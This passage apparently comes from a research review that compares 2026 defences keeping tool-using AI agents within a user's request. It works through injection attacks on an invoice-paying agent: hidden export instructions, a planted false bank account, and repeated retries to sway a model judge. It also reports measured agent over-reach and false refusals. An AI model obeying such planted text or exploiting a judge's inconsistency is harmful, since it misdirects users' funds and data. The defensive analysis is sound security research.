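Zhu and Wang have worked out this design in the most detail. Their prototype stores the limits in an intent certificate and enforces them at a gateway between the agent and the company's services. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, had already specified the gateway itself, which checks static permissions and holds risky changes as drafts. The certificate adds a check against the current request:

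1. **Certificate.** The gateway receives Dana's authenticated message and creates a certificate from it, using written rules, a language model or both.
2. **Tool list.** The gateway starts with the tools that the static policy allows and removes those the certificate doesn't justify. The agent's model sees only the rest.
3. **Check.** When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks the static policy first. It then checks that the certificate is still valid and that the tool, its arguments and its likely effect are all within the certificate's limits.
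4. **Outcome.** The gateway refuses the call, asks Dana to clarify, saves a draft, runs a preflight (a trial run that estimates the effect), waits for confirmation, or executes the call.

Zhu and Wang recommend a separate certificate for each step of a request like Dana's, because one broad certificate would let the agent use the payment permission while it is still reading invoices. If she writes in September 2026, her certificates might look like this:

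| | Certificate 1: summary | Certificate 2: payment |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | Read, summarise | Create |
| Refused actions | Create, update, delete, export, administer | Update, delete, export, administer |
| Resources | Invoices dated 1 to 31 August 2026 | Invoice 4471 |
| Effects | No changes and no export | One payment of 1,240 euros |
| Furthest permitted outcome | Execute | Save a draft |
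| Lifetime | Five minutes | Five minutes |

Each certificate also contains a hash of Dana's message, a confidence score, and identifiers for Dana, the agent's key and the session. An agent with a different key can't use the certificate. The confidence score can only make the gateway more cautious. A low score leads to a question for Dana, and a medium score leads to a draft or preflight. Only a high score on a low-risk task allows immediate execution.

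### Four calls against the certificates

The agent calls `read_invoices` for 1 to 31 August. The static policy and certificate 1 both allow the call, so the gateway executes it. If the agent had asked for January to August with the same tool, the gateway would have refused because the dates exceed the limit.

**A hidden export instruction.** The white text in the supplier's invoice contains an instruction to export everything. The gateway has already removed `export_invoices` from the tool list, so the model would not normally choose it. If the hidden text names the tool and the model calls it anyway, the gateway rejects the call because exporting is a refused action. An attacker might try to get the same data through the reading tool, but the date limit would restrict the results to August's invoices.

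**The model writes the wrong amount**, 12,400 euros instead of 1,240. Hiding tools doesn't help because Certificate 2 allows the agent to create a payment. Only the check on the amount catches the error. The gateway should refuse the call or ask Dana about it, without saving a draft.

**An instruction planted in an attachment.** A file attached to invoice 4471 gives a false new bank account for the supplier. The model proposes a payment of 1,240 euros to that account for the invoice. Dana didn't mention an account, so the certificate doesn't restrict which one is paid, and the call passes every check. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that stopping an attack on the details of an already authorised action requires a further check on where those details came from.

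### Staying within static policy and staying within the request

Let *S* be the set of calls that the static policy allows and *C* the set that the certificate allows. The gateway accepts only calls in both:

*A* = *S* ∩ *C*

It follows that *A* ⊆ *S*, so the agent's authority for the session never exceeds the static policy. This holds even if an attacker completely controls the program that writes certificates. The worst certificate would allow everything, which would leave the agent with its ordinary static permissions. The only assumption is that every call goes through the gateway.

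The second guarantee is that the agent stays within Dana's request. Let *R* be the set of calls that her request justifies. If the certificate is faithful, meaning no broader than her request, then *C* ⊆ *R*, and so *A* ⊆ *R*. If certificate 2 had no limit on the amount, *C* would include a payment of 12,400 euros, and the gateway could accept it.

The gateway also has to estimate each call's effect correctly. If `draft_payment` also emails the supplier and the gateway doesn't account for this, the call could do more than Dana asked, even if the certificate is perfect. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, the gateway refuses the call or asks for clarification when it can't establish an upper limit on the call's effect.

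The first guarantee is easier to prove but less useful, because the company was already relying on the static policy. All the protection that certificates add comes from the second guarantee.

### Results for intent certificates

Zhu and Wang measure two kinds of failure. The unsafe execution rate is the share of attack or mismatched tasks that end in a completed unsafe action. Unsafe accepted authority is the share in which the gateway accepts a call that goes beyond the request, even if the result is only a draft, a preflight or a request for confirmation. They count drafts because a draft stays in the system, takes up a reviewer's time and may mislead the person who approves it.

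| Test | Who wrote the certificates | Unsafe executions | Unsafe accepted authority | Legitimate tasks completed without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 176 synthetic tasks | The researchers | 0 of 74 | 0 of 74 | 44 of 102 |
| 306 end-to-end trials | Language models | 0 of 198 | 40 of 198 | 0 of 108 |
| 36 trials on an external subset | Language models | 0 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 0 of 12 |

In Zhu and Wang's first test, a scripted planner made the calls and the researchers supplied correct certificates. They counted a failure if the gateway accepted an unjustified call or merely showed the agent a risky tool it didn't need. The failure rate was 100% with the ordinary gateway and zero with certificates.

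This comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is. The ordinary gateway shows every tool that the static policy allows, so it fails the combined measure even if nothing goes wrong. It also had no unsafe executions. The test shows that the code enforces a correct certificate and adds little delay. The median request took 0.25 milliseconds, compared with 0.17 for the ordinary gateway, although both ran on one machine.

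In the 306 trials, three open-weight models wrote the certificates and planned the calls, with each model attempting 34 tasks three times. Unsafe accepted authority ranged from 0.0909 for Llama-3.3-70B (6 of 66 attack or ambiguous trials) to 0.2727 for Qwen3-Next-80B (18 of 66). All 40 unsafe cases across the three models ended as unexecuted drafts. In 24 of them, the certificate's limits were missing or too loose to catch an inflated amount or similar excess. In the other 16, misleading tool information led the model to present a deletion as the creation of a new record.

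The system had no unsafe executions, but this is weak evidence that certificates work, because it also didn't complete any legitimate tasks without review. Of the 108 legitimate trials, 36 produced a draft and 67 failed because the model wrote a malformed call. Zhu and Wang also didn't run the same models through the gateway without certificates, so the gateway's existing draft rules alone might have prevented every unsafe execution.

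The 36-trial subset is only loosely "external" because Zhu and Wang wrote its 12 tasks themselves, following the structure of four public benchmarks. The gateway blocked or queried all six trials with injected text. The five unsafe drafts came from inflated amounts and misleading tools, as in the larger test.

Zhu and Wang also asked the same three models to turn 55 requests into certificates, which helps explain these failures. The models identified the right kind of action 73% to 85% of the time, but the right resource limits only 18% to 58%. They would probably recognise that Dana wants a payment, but they are much less reliable at recording which invoice it is for.

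Zhu and Wang then rescored the recorded trials under stricter rules for limits. The first set reduced the unsafe drafts from 40 to 15, and a second set removed the rest. But the number of legitimate tasks that produced a draft also fell, from 36 of 108 to 15. They wrote the new rules after studying these failures and didn't run the models again, so the rules might do worse on new tasks.

### Deciding which source may set each field

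The false bank account passed because the certificate didn't limit where an account number could come from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) addresses this with IntentCap, a prototype that divides a permission into fields and allows exactly one source to set each field.

| Source | What it may set | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| User's intent | The goal, selected objects, destinations and approvals | Pay 1,240 euros for invoice 4471 |
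| Workflow instructions | The steps of the procedure | Check the invoice, then draft the payment |
| Tool schema | The format of the call and the scope of the credential | `draft_payment` needs an invoice number and an amount |
| Runtime environment | Observed values, such as file contents and tool results | The text of the invoices |

The supplier's attachment belongs to the runtime environment. The agent may use its figures in the summary but may not use it to set the destination of a payment.

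IntentCap calls a permission a lease, which covers one operation and specifies its arguments, a budget, an expiry time and a limit on delegation. A language model proposes the lease, and for any field that belongs to the user, it must identify the part of the user's input that it copied. A fixed checker looks for that part in the input before the call runs. Dana's input doesn't contain the false account number, so the checker refuses the payment.

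The same rule prevents some accidents. Zheng and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results in a named code repository. If the agent's software mistakes a table header for the repository's name, the report goes to the wrong place even though no attacker is involved. IntentCap would block this because the user didn't supply that name.

The rule can also block a correct payment, because the agent would get the supplier's real account number by looking it up in the company's supplier register, and the rule treats that lookup like any other tool result. Dana would apparently have to enter the number herself or explicitly authorise the agent to select it from the register.

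Zheng and colleagues tested the checker mainly by replaying events from four public benchmarks. It accepted none of the 3,746 security-sensitive events that it should have refused. In tests of legitimate actions, it covered all 3,813 reference actions in one test and passed 2,554 of 2,556 applicable checks. When they merged all four sources into one trusted source, the checker wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events. When they let the runtime environment set fields that belong to tool schemas, it wrongly accepted 1,662.

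These comparisons show that the checker depends on the separation between sources. They don't show how well IntentCap would protect a working agent, because the replays didn't involve an attacker adapting to the system. Zheng and colleagues leave end-to-end attack success, the added delay and attacks on the source labels to future work.

IntentCap also avoids part of the problem that caused Zhu and Wang's failures by taking the user's maximum authority from structured fields, such as selected files, named destinations and explicit approvals. Dana could select invoice 4471 from a list, but if she only writes a sentence, some program still has to fill in the fields. If she pastes the supplier's email into her message, the prototype doesn't let the pasted text set any destination, as a precaution.

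### When a trusted value is the wrong one

A value from an acceptable source can still be wrong. If Dana asks the agent to email the summary to her manager, the agent might take the legal team's address from the company directory by mistake. Nobody has injected anything, and the directory is trustworthy, so a check on sources alone would allow the email.

*Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* calls such values "trusted-but-unauthorized". Its prototype, IntentFlow, checks the arguments of each call as well as the tool. It follows the approach of *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026), which separates arguments that carry authority from those that mainly carry content. An email's recipient is in the first group and its body text is in the second. An authority-bearing argument with value *v* is safe only if

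the user's intent authorises *v*, **and** *v* comes from a source allowed for that argument.

To apply the first condition, IntentFlow turns the request into an intent contract, a list of the action and the values the user authorised. A directory of 77 hand-written aliases translates phrases such as "my manager" into addresses. The legal team's address doesn't match the manager's, so IntentFlow blocks the email.

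The main test used 200 synthetic attacks and 200 matching legitimate tasks. Every check below started with the correct intent where it needed one:

| What the check examines | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the action matches the request | 200 | 0 |
| The source of each argument | 101 | 0 |
| The values of recipients, participants, paths and web endpoints | 74 | 0 |
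| A simplified version of Progent | 36 | About 14 |
| IntentFlow | 24 | 0 |

The first row strongly supports checking a tool call's arguments as well as its action. All 200 attacks used an action that the user had requested and changed only the arguments, so a check on the action alone stopped none of them. The comparison with Progent is weaker evidence, because IntentFlow's developers wrote the simplified version of Progent themselves and left out its language model.

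IntentFlow blocked all 134 attacks on authority-bearing arguments. The 24 attacks that succeeded instead put harmful text into email subjects, event descriptions or files, which IntentFlow doesn't inspect for meaning. The 12% success rate therefore depends on how many such attacks the developers included.

A separate set of 50 attacks used wrong values from trusted sources. A check on the values' sources let all 50 through, while IntentFlow stopped them all. Requiring each value to appear word for word in the request also stopped all 50, but this rule refused 16 of 50 legitimate requests because they used an alias.

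IntentFlow also refuses some legitimate tasks. It refused 4 of 50 harder legitimate tasks and 5 of 20 that the developers adapted from AgentDojo, mostly or entirely because of mismatched aliases. It refused a larger share in a test with web addresses it couldn't trace, unless a person could confirm them. The median decision took 63.6 milliseconds and 5% took more than 242.2, not counting the language model call that extracts the user's intent.

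The prototype's value matching also has a loophole, since for most authority-bearing arguments it accepts any value that appears in the request. If Dana writes "send it to my manager, not to legal-team@company.com", IntentFlow would apparently accept the forbidden address as the recipient.

The developers also tested IntentFlow with a live planner, a July 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. They supplied the correct intent and labelled the injected documents in advance. The model proposed a harmful call in 17 of 110 attack tasks, and IntentFlow blocked all 17. It let 48 of 50 legitimate tasks run. This is encouraging, but with only 17 harmful calls tested, the true blocking rate could be as low as about 82%. A newer model might also propose different calls, and a deployed system wouldn't have correct labels supplied in advance.

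### Errors in turning language into limits

All three teams tested their own prototypes, largely on synthetic tasks or replayed events. When the tests supplied correct limits and labels, the checks worked almost perfectly on the cases they cover. In Zhu and Wang's end-to-end trials, models also had to produce the limits from a request, and about a fifth of the attack or ambiguous trials ended in an unsafe draft.

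IntentFlow reports that replacing the supplied intent with a live model's interpretation changed no decisions on the 400 main tasks, but it acknowledges that these tasks don't test interpretation hard enough to show that it is accurate. Identifying which arguments carry authority is another source of error. On tools from other companies, IntentFlow's automatic method missed 25.9% of the arguments that should have received the strict check.

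Tests by other researchers support this. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran four existing defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small, and had each model write its own limits. Under Progent's design, attacks succeeded on 14 of the 15 models. The policies were also too narrow for some legitimate work, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 59.4% to 43.8%. The larger of these models didn't reliably write better limits, though the largest commercial models weren't tested.

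Xu and colleagues cite IntentCap as another system in which a model writes the authorisation. This criticism seems only partly fair, because IntentCap's model proposes each lease but the checker rejects anything beyond what the user has selected or named.

Their own prototype, CapLite, sets limits with fixed rules instead of a model. Before the agent reads any tool results, CapLite fixes the list of actions that change something. It then requires every recipient, amount and identifier to match a value in the request exactly. None of the 13,935 attack attempts produced a harmful tool call, but CapLite completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. Most of the loss came from small models that planned badly, though exact matching also blocked tasks in which the user had described a recipient without naming one. In use, CapLite would ask the user about such values, but nobody answered in the tests.

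A less strict approach still loses some legitimate work, though less. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) derives a plan from the user's objective and flags any tool outside it. This cut attack success by about 93% in replayed tests, but at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan had left out.

Even a perfect interpretation can't supply a limit that the request doesn't contain. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, where it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to 5.6%. Twelve of the 16 attacks that still succeeded came from two requests, both to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account. Dana's request has the same gap.

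Yu and colleagues use a rule from the company's written policy that allows payments only to recipients whom the user has named or who appear in earlier transactions. A model translates the policy into rules in advance, and fixed checks then look for mistakes in them. The checks are necessary because 37% of the candidate rules for an airline had structural defects. One rule required customers to authenticate before any action, which blocked the tools that authenticate them.

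In the banking tests, the rule stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a genuine bill to a new payee. In 8 of 288 attack trials, the agent still sent the injected payment to a recipient it had paid before. In Dana's case, such a rule would stop the payment to the false account, but it would also block a genuine change of bank until someone approved it. It wouldn't stop an unrequested payment to another regular supplier, but a certificate limited to invoice 4471 would.

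## Letting a language model judge whether an action fits the request

Dana's second intent certificate allows the agent only to create a payment for invoice 4471. If the agent tried to look up the supplier's bank details first, Zhu and Wang's gateway would refuse or ask Dana. Whoever wrote the certificate could have included the supplier register, but only if they had foreseen this step. A colleague who knew the work would allow the lookup at once, and several recent designs try to use a language model to make that kind of judgement.

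### What a model can judge that a rule can't

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives two examples of steps that are hard to list in advance. In one, a user asks an agent to reply to an email with a named file from a cloud drive, and the agent has to search the drive and inspect several files to find the right one. In the other, a user asks an agent to log in to a website, which emails a one-time code with instructions to enter it on a confirmation page. A rule against following instructions from outside would stop the agent from finishing the login.

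Whether a call fits a request also depends partly on meaning. Wang and colleagues, who surveyed production agents in April 2026, give the example of deleting all temporary files in a project folder. Whether that is safe depends on how the user works with the project, which a list of forbidden commands can't capture.

The same paper argues against relying on a model as the judge. If an attacker's hidden text can mislead the agent's model, it may also mislead the judge. The paper also cites research in which specially trained judge models became much less accurate on material unlike their training data. Because a model's output varies, the judge may also give different answers to the same question.

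Companies use model judges anyway. *Intent Contracts* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a model classifies proposed actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Leaving these out gives injected text fewer ways to reach the classifier, but also hides the agent's reason for the call. Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026, so the April survey's finding that no production system checks actions against the user's prompt seems too strong.

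### Five labels and a fixed policy

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, limit the model to describing each call. It chooses five labels from fixed lists, and a written policy turns the labels into a decision. For the bank details lookup, the labels might be:

| Question | Possible labels | Likely label for the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user want an action? | True, false | True |
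| How clear is the goal? | Clear, ambiguous, incomprehensible | Clear |
| Could the action cause irreversible harm or disclose private data? | High risk, low risk | Either |
| Does the tool serve the goal? | Direct, prerequisite, supporting, misaligned | Prerequisite |
| Does the request justify the arguments? | Aligned, misaligned | Aligned |

A "direct" tool does what the user mainly asked for. A "prerequisite" has to run first, a "supporting" tool is useful but not essential, and a "misaligned" one is irrelevant.

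The policy denies any call if the user didn't want an action, the goal is incomprehensible, or the tool or its arguments are misaligned. It also denies a high-risk call if the goal is ambiguous or the tool is supporting, and it allows all other calls. The labels have 2 × 3 × 2 × 4 × 2 = 96 possible combinations, of which only eight are allowed, so an administrator could review every one.

If the model's output is malformed, the software labels the call incomprehensible, high-risk and misaligned, and the policy denies it. After any denial, the agent receives a reason and can try something else.

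The policy allows the lookup with the labels in the table, whichever risk label the model assigns. But if the model labels the lookup high risk and "supporting" instead of "prerequisite", the policy denies it.

The payment is harder to judge. Dana didn't name an account, so the supplier's real account number and the false one in the attachment both appear only in tool results. The model is supposed to label such a value misaligned if the request doesn't need it, but a payment does need an account number. So the model has to decide which source to believe, and no rule in the policy would correct it if it chose the attachment.

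### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on 7,545 attack cases from AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, some of which require an agent to act on useful instructions from third parties. In each test, the same model ran the agent and chose the labels. Weighted by the number of cases, the results were:

| | MiniMax-M2.7 alone | With MetaPermit | Qwen3-235B alone | With MetaPermit |
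|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 2.85% | 0.08% | 26.49% | 0% |
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 72% | 69% | 65% | 71% |
| AgentDyn tasks completed | 47% | 28% | 58% | 14% |

The 0.08% represents six cases. Ma and colleagues found that the attacker's text appeared only in the model's private reasoning in these cases and that no harmful call was carried out.

The paper doesn't report how often the labels were correct, how many legitimate calls the policy refused, or how much money and time the labelling took. The drop in completed tasks is the closest evidence on false refusals, though agents also fail for other reasons. On AgentDyn, the drop is large enough to make the system impractical for many uses. Cost and delay could also be considerable, since each new tool call needs an extra model query that includes all the earlier tool results.

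Labels worked better than asking the same model to answer "permit" or "deny" directly. On a matched sample, Qwen3-235B completed 29.25% of tasks with labels and 12.75% with direct answers. For MiniMax-M2.7, the figures were 45.66% and 41.96%.

Ma and colleagues also tried to mislead the labelling model. They gave it 95 harmful calls with injected text that revealed the labels and the rule for permission and told the model which labels to choose. The policy permitted none of the calls. The text changed the risk label from high to low in 16.8% of cases, but the labels for the tool or its arguments still blocked those calls. This is encouraging, but an attacker who could refine the text over many attempts would be a harder test.

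Ma and colleagues write that retrieved text can't influence two of the labels, whether the user wants an action and how clear the goal is, because these depend only on the request. This security claim doesn't quite match the system they tested, in which the model chose all five labels in one query that included the tool results. With the injected text present, the first label changed in about 2% of cases and the second in about 1%. This may have been random variation, but ruling out any influence would require choosing these two labels in a separate query containing only Dana's message.

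### The same question twenty times

To measure consistency, Ma and colleagues submitted each of 50 authorisation queries 20 times without changing anything. All five labels stayed the same for only three queries. The final verdict stayed the same for 21 queries, compared with 16 when the model gave the verdict directly.

Some of the variation in labels doesn't change the verdict, because the policy gives the same verdict for many combinations of labels. Even so, 29 of the 50 queries received both verdicts at least once. Dana's agent might be allowed to look up a supplier's bank details on Monday and be refused on Tuesday.

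An attacker can also exploit an inconsistent judge by trying again. If the system would permit a particular harmful call 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. MetaPermit reuses its labels when a query exactly matches an earlier one. But each denial adds a message to the history that the model receives, so a second attempt would apparently count as a new query. Limiting repeated attempts would help.

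### A planner with no tools

In *Intent Contracts*, a model also writes the tool call. Two of its four authors designed the intent certificates, but here the limits come from the agent's side. The planning model has no tools and has to request each step. For the lookup, the process might go like this:

1. **Contract.** The planner states a goal of at most 100 words: "Read the bank details of the supplier on invoice 4471 from the supplier register, because the draft payment needs an account." It quotes Dana's words, "draft a payment for 4471", and fills in scope fields that limit which network addresses the step may contact and where it may write.
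2. **Validation.** Ordinary code checks that the quotation appears word for word in Dana's message, that the scope is no wider than the configured limits, and that the goal doesn't contain a command.
3. **Execution.** A second, smaller model compares the contract with Dana's message. It writes one tool call for the part she authorised, or declines.
4. **Result.** The planner receives the bank details. The second model receives only the size of the output and a code showing whether the call succeeded.

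The second model would probably allow the lookup, since the contract explains why the payment needs it. It would have more trouble with the next contract, in which the planner supplies the account number. If the planner took the false number from the attachment, the quotation would still be genuine. The second model can't read the register or the attachment, so it couldn't check the number against either.

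### When the planner adds work

Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested what happens when a planner does work that nobody requested. They added a harmless extra request to the planner's copy of the user's message, while the code and the second model received the original. They compared contracts with a reviewer, which used the same small model and was given the planner's goal, quotation and exact command. The reviewer could only approve or refuse the whole command.

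The agent completed the user's task in 27 of 30 runs with contracts and in 16 of 30 with the reviewer. It did not carry out the extra work under either arrangement. If Dana's planner combined the draft payment with an email to the supplier, a reviewer would have to refuse both, but the second model could draft the payment and leave out the email. With the reviewer, the agent usually finished the task only if the planner resubmitted the command without the extra part. The test was small, with ten tasks that the researchers wrote themselves and ran three times each.

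Contracts didn't reduce unauthorised actions. The researchers tested this on 96 ambiguous requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear storage. Many runs stopped because of an unexplained term in the original wording, so the researchers repeated the test with the term explained. In the table, the "blind" reviewer didn't see the planner's goal or quotation:

| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions, original wording | Unauthorised actions, term explained | Safe completions, term explained | Median time, term explained |
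|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone, with tools | 15 of 96 | 14 of 96 | 21 of 96 | 24.5 seconds |
| Blind reviewer | 10 of 96 | 25 of 96 | 32 of 96 | 74.2 seconds |
| Reviewer who saw the goal | 2 of 96 | 18 of 96 | 19 of 96 | 104.5 seconds |
| Contracts | 10 of 96 | 29 of 96 | 35 of 96 | 209.8 seconds |

The arrangements differed mainly in how often they acted. Once the researchers had explained the term, between 40% and 49% of the runs that changed anything under each arrangement changed something they shouldn't have. All these mistakes involved requests for a range of objects, such as "my stale jobs for ticket range 48xx". The planner chose the wrong jobs, and the second model couldn't check which jobs belonged to the user. An extra instruction to decline when unsure made no real difference, with 30 unauthorised actions when it was included and 29 when it wasn't.

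The contracts did leave a good record. Each one listed every object its step changed, including the wrong ones, so an investigator could find the mistake by comparing the contract with the request.

These results come from one pair of models, with gpt-6.1-terra as the planner and GLM-5.3-Flash as the second model. They cover ordinary over-reach by a cooperative planner. Nobody tried to deceive either model, so the results don't show whether contracts would protect against the hidden line in the supplier's invoice.

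### Asking a model only about missing steps

ToolFence uses a model less often. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, a model turns the user's request into permissions that specify the tools, the sources of their arguments and a budget. A fixed program then checks every call. It blocks calls that break a limit and sends calls with no matching permission to a separate model. If that model judges the call necessary, it adds a narrow permission and the program checks the call again. Later calls of the same kind don't need another judgement.

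This suits the bank details lookup well, because the model would have to approve it only once. The program would then block payment to the false account if the permissions require the account number to come from the supplier register, but allow it if they accept any number in the invoice file, including its attachments.

Li and colleagues report that ToolFence reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 21.2% to zero with the model Qwen3-max, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by two percentage points. On a subset of tasks, they measured a runtime overhead of 1.63 times, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, an earlier defence that tracks where each piece of data came from. As with the other designs, the developers ran the tests themselves.

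### Does a fixed policy make the decision deterministic?

NIST wants access decisions to be deterministic, and its October tenets state that "guardrails alone are insufficient", according to Biometric Update. In August, NIST wrote that "model-only" guardrails were not yet fully equipped for the new security problems that agents bring.

MetaPermit's developers could argue that it meets this demand, because a fixed policy makes the final decision. Let *x* be a proposed call with its context, *L*(*x*) the labels the model chooses, and *P* the policy. The verdict is

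*P*(*L*(*x*))

*P* always gives the same verdict for the same labels, so MetaPermit qualifies as deterministic if only the last step has to be. It doesn't qualify if the same call in the same context must always get the same verdict, because 29 of the 50 repeated queries received both verdicts.

The first interpretation has some merit, because every policy engine depends on facts from elsewhere, and some of those facts are wrong. If a staff directory listed Dana in the wrong department, nobody would call the resulting decision non-deterministic. But the directory gives the same answer until someone edits it, while a model may label the same request "aligned" on one run and not on the next. A supplier can also change the model's label with a line of white text, which would have no effect on the directory.

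The second interpretation also fits NIST's purpose better. NIST lists deterministic decisions as a defence against confused deputies, but a fixed policy offers limited protection if an outsider's text can change the facts it uses. An auditor could rerun the policy on the recorded labels and get the same verdict, but rerunning the model might not produce the same labels.

Ma and colleagues left the labelling model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at the provider's default. Lowering it might make the labels more consistent, but an injection that misleads the model would then mislead it more consistently too.

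ToolFence is closer than Intent Contracts to what NIST asks for because a fixed program checks every call, although a model can add permissions while the task is running. In Intent Contracts, code checks the quotation and the scope, but a model decides whether Dana's words authorise the step.

A company could still use a model's judgement where a mistake would do little harm. If the model wrongly approves a lookup in the supplier register, the agent reads bank details that Dana is already allowed to read. If it wrongly approves the payment, the company could lose 1,240 euros, so that decision should depend on a fixed rule about the account's source or on Dana's approval. An administrator should decide in advance for which tools the model's judgement is enough. MetaPermit instead has the labelling model assess risk, and injected text changed the risk label more often than any other.
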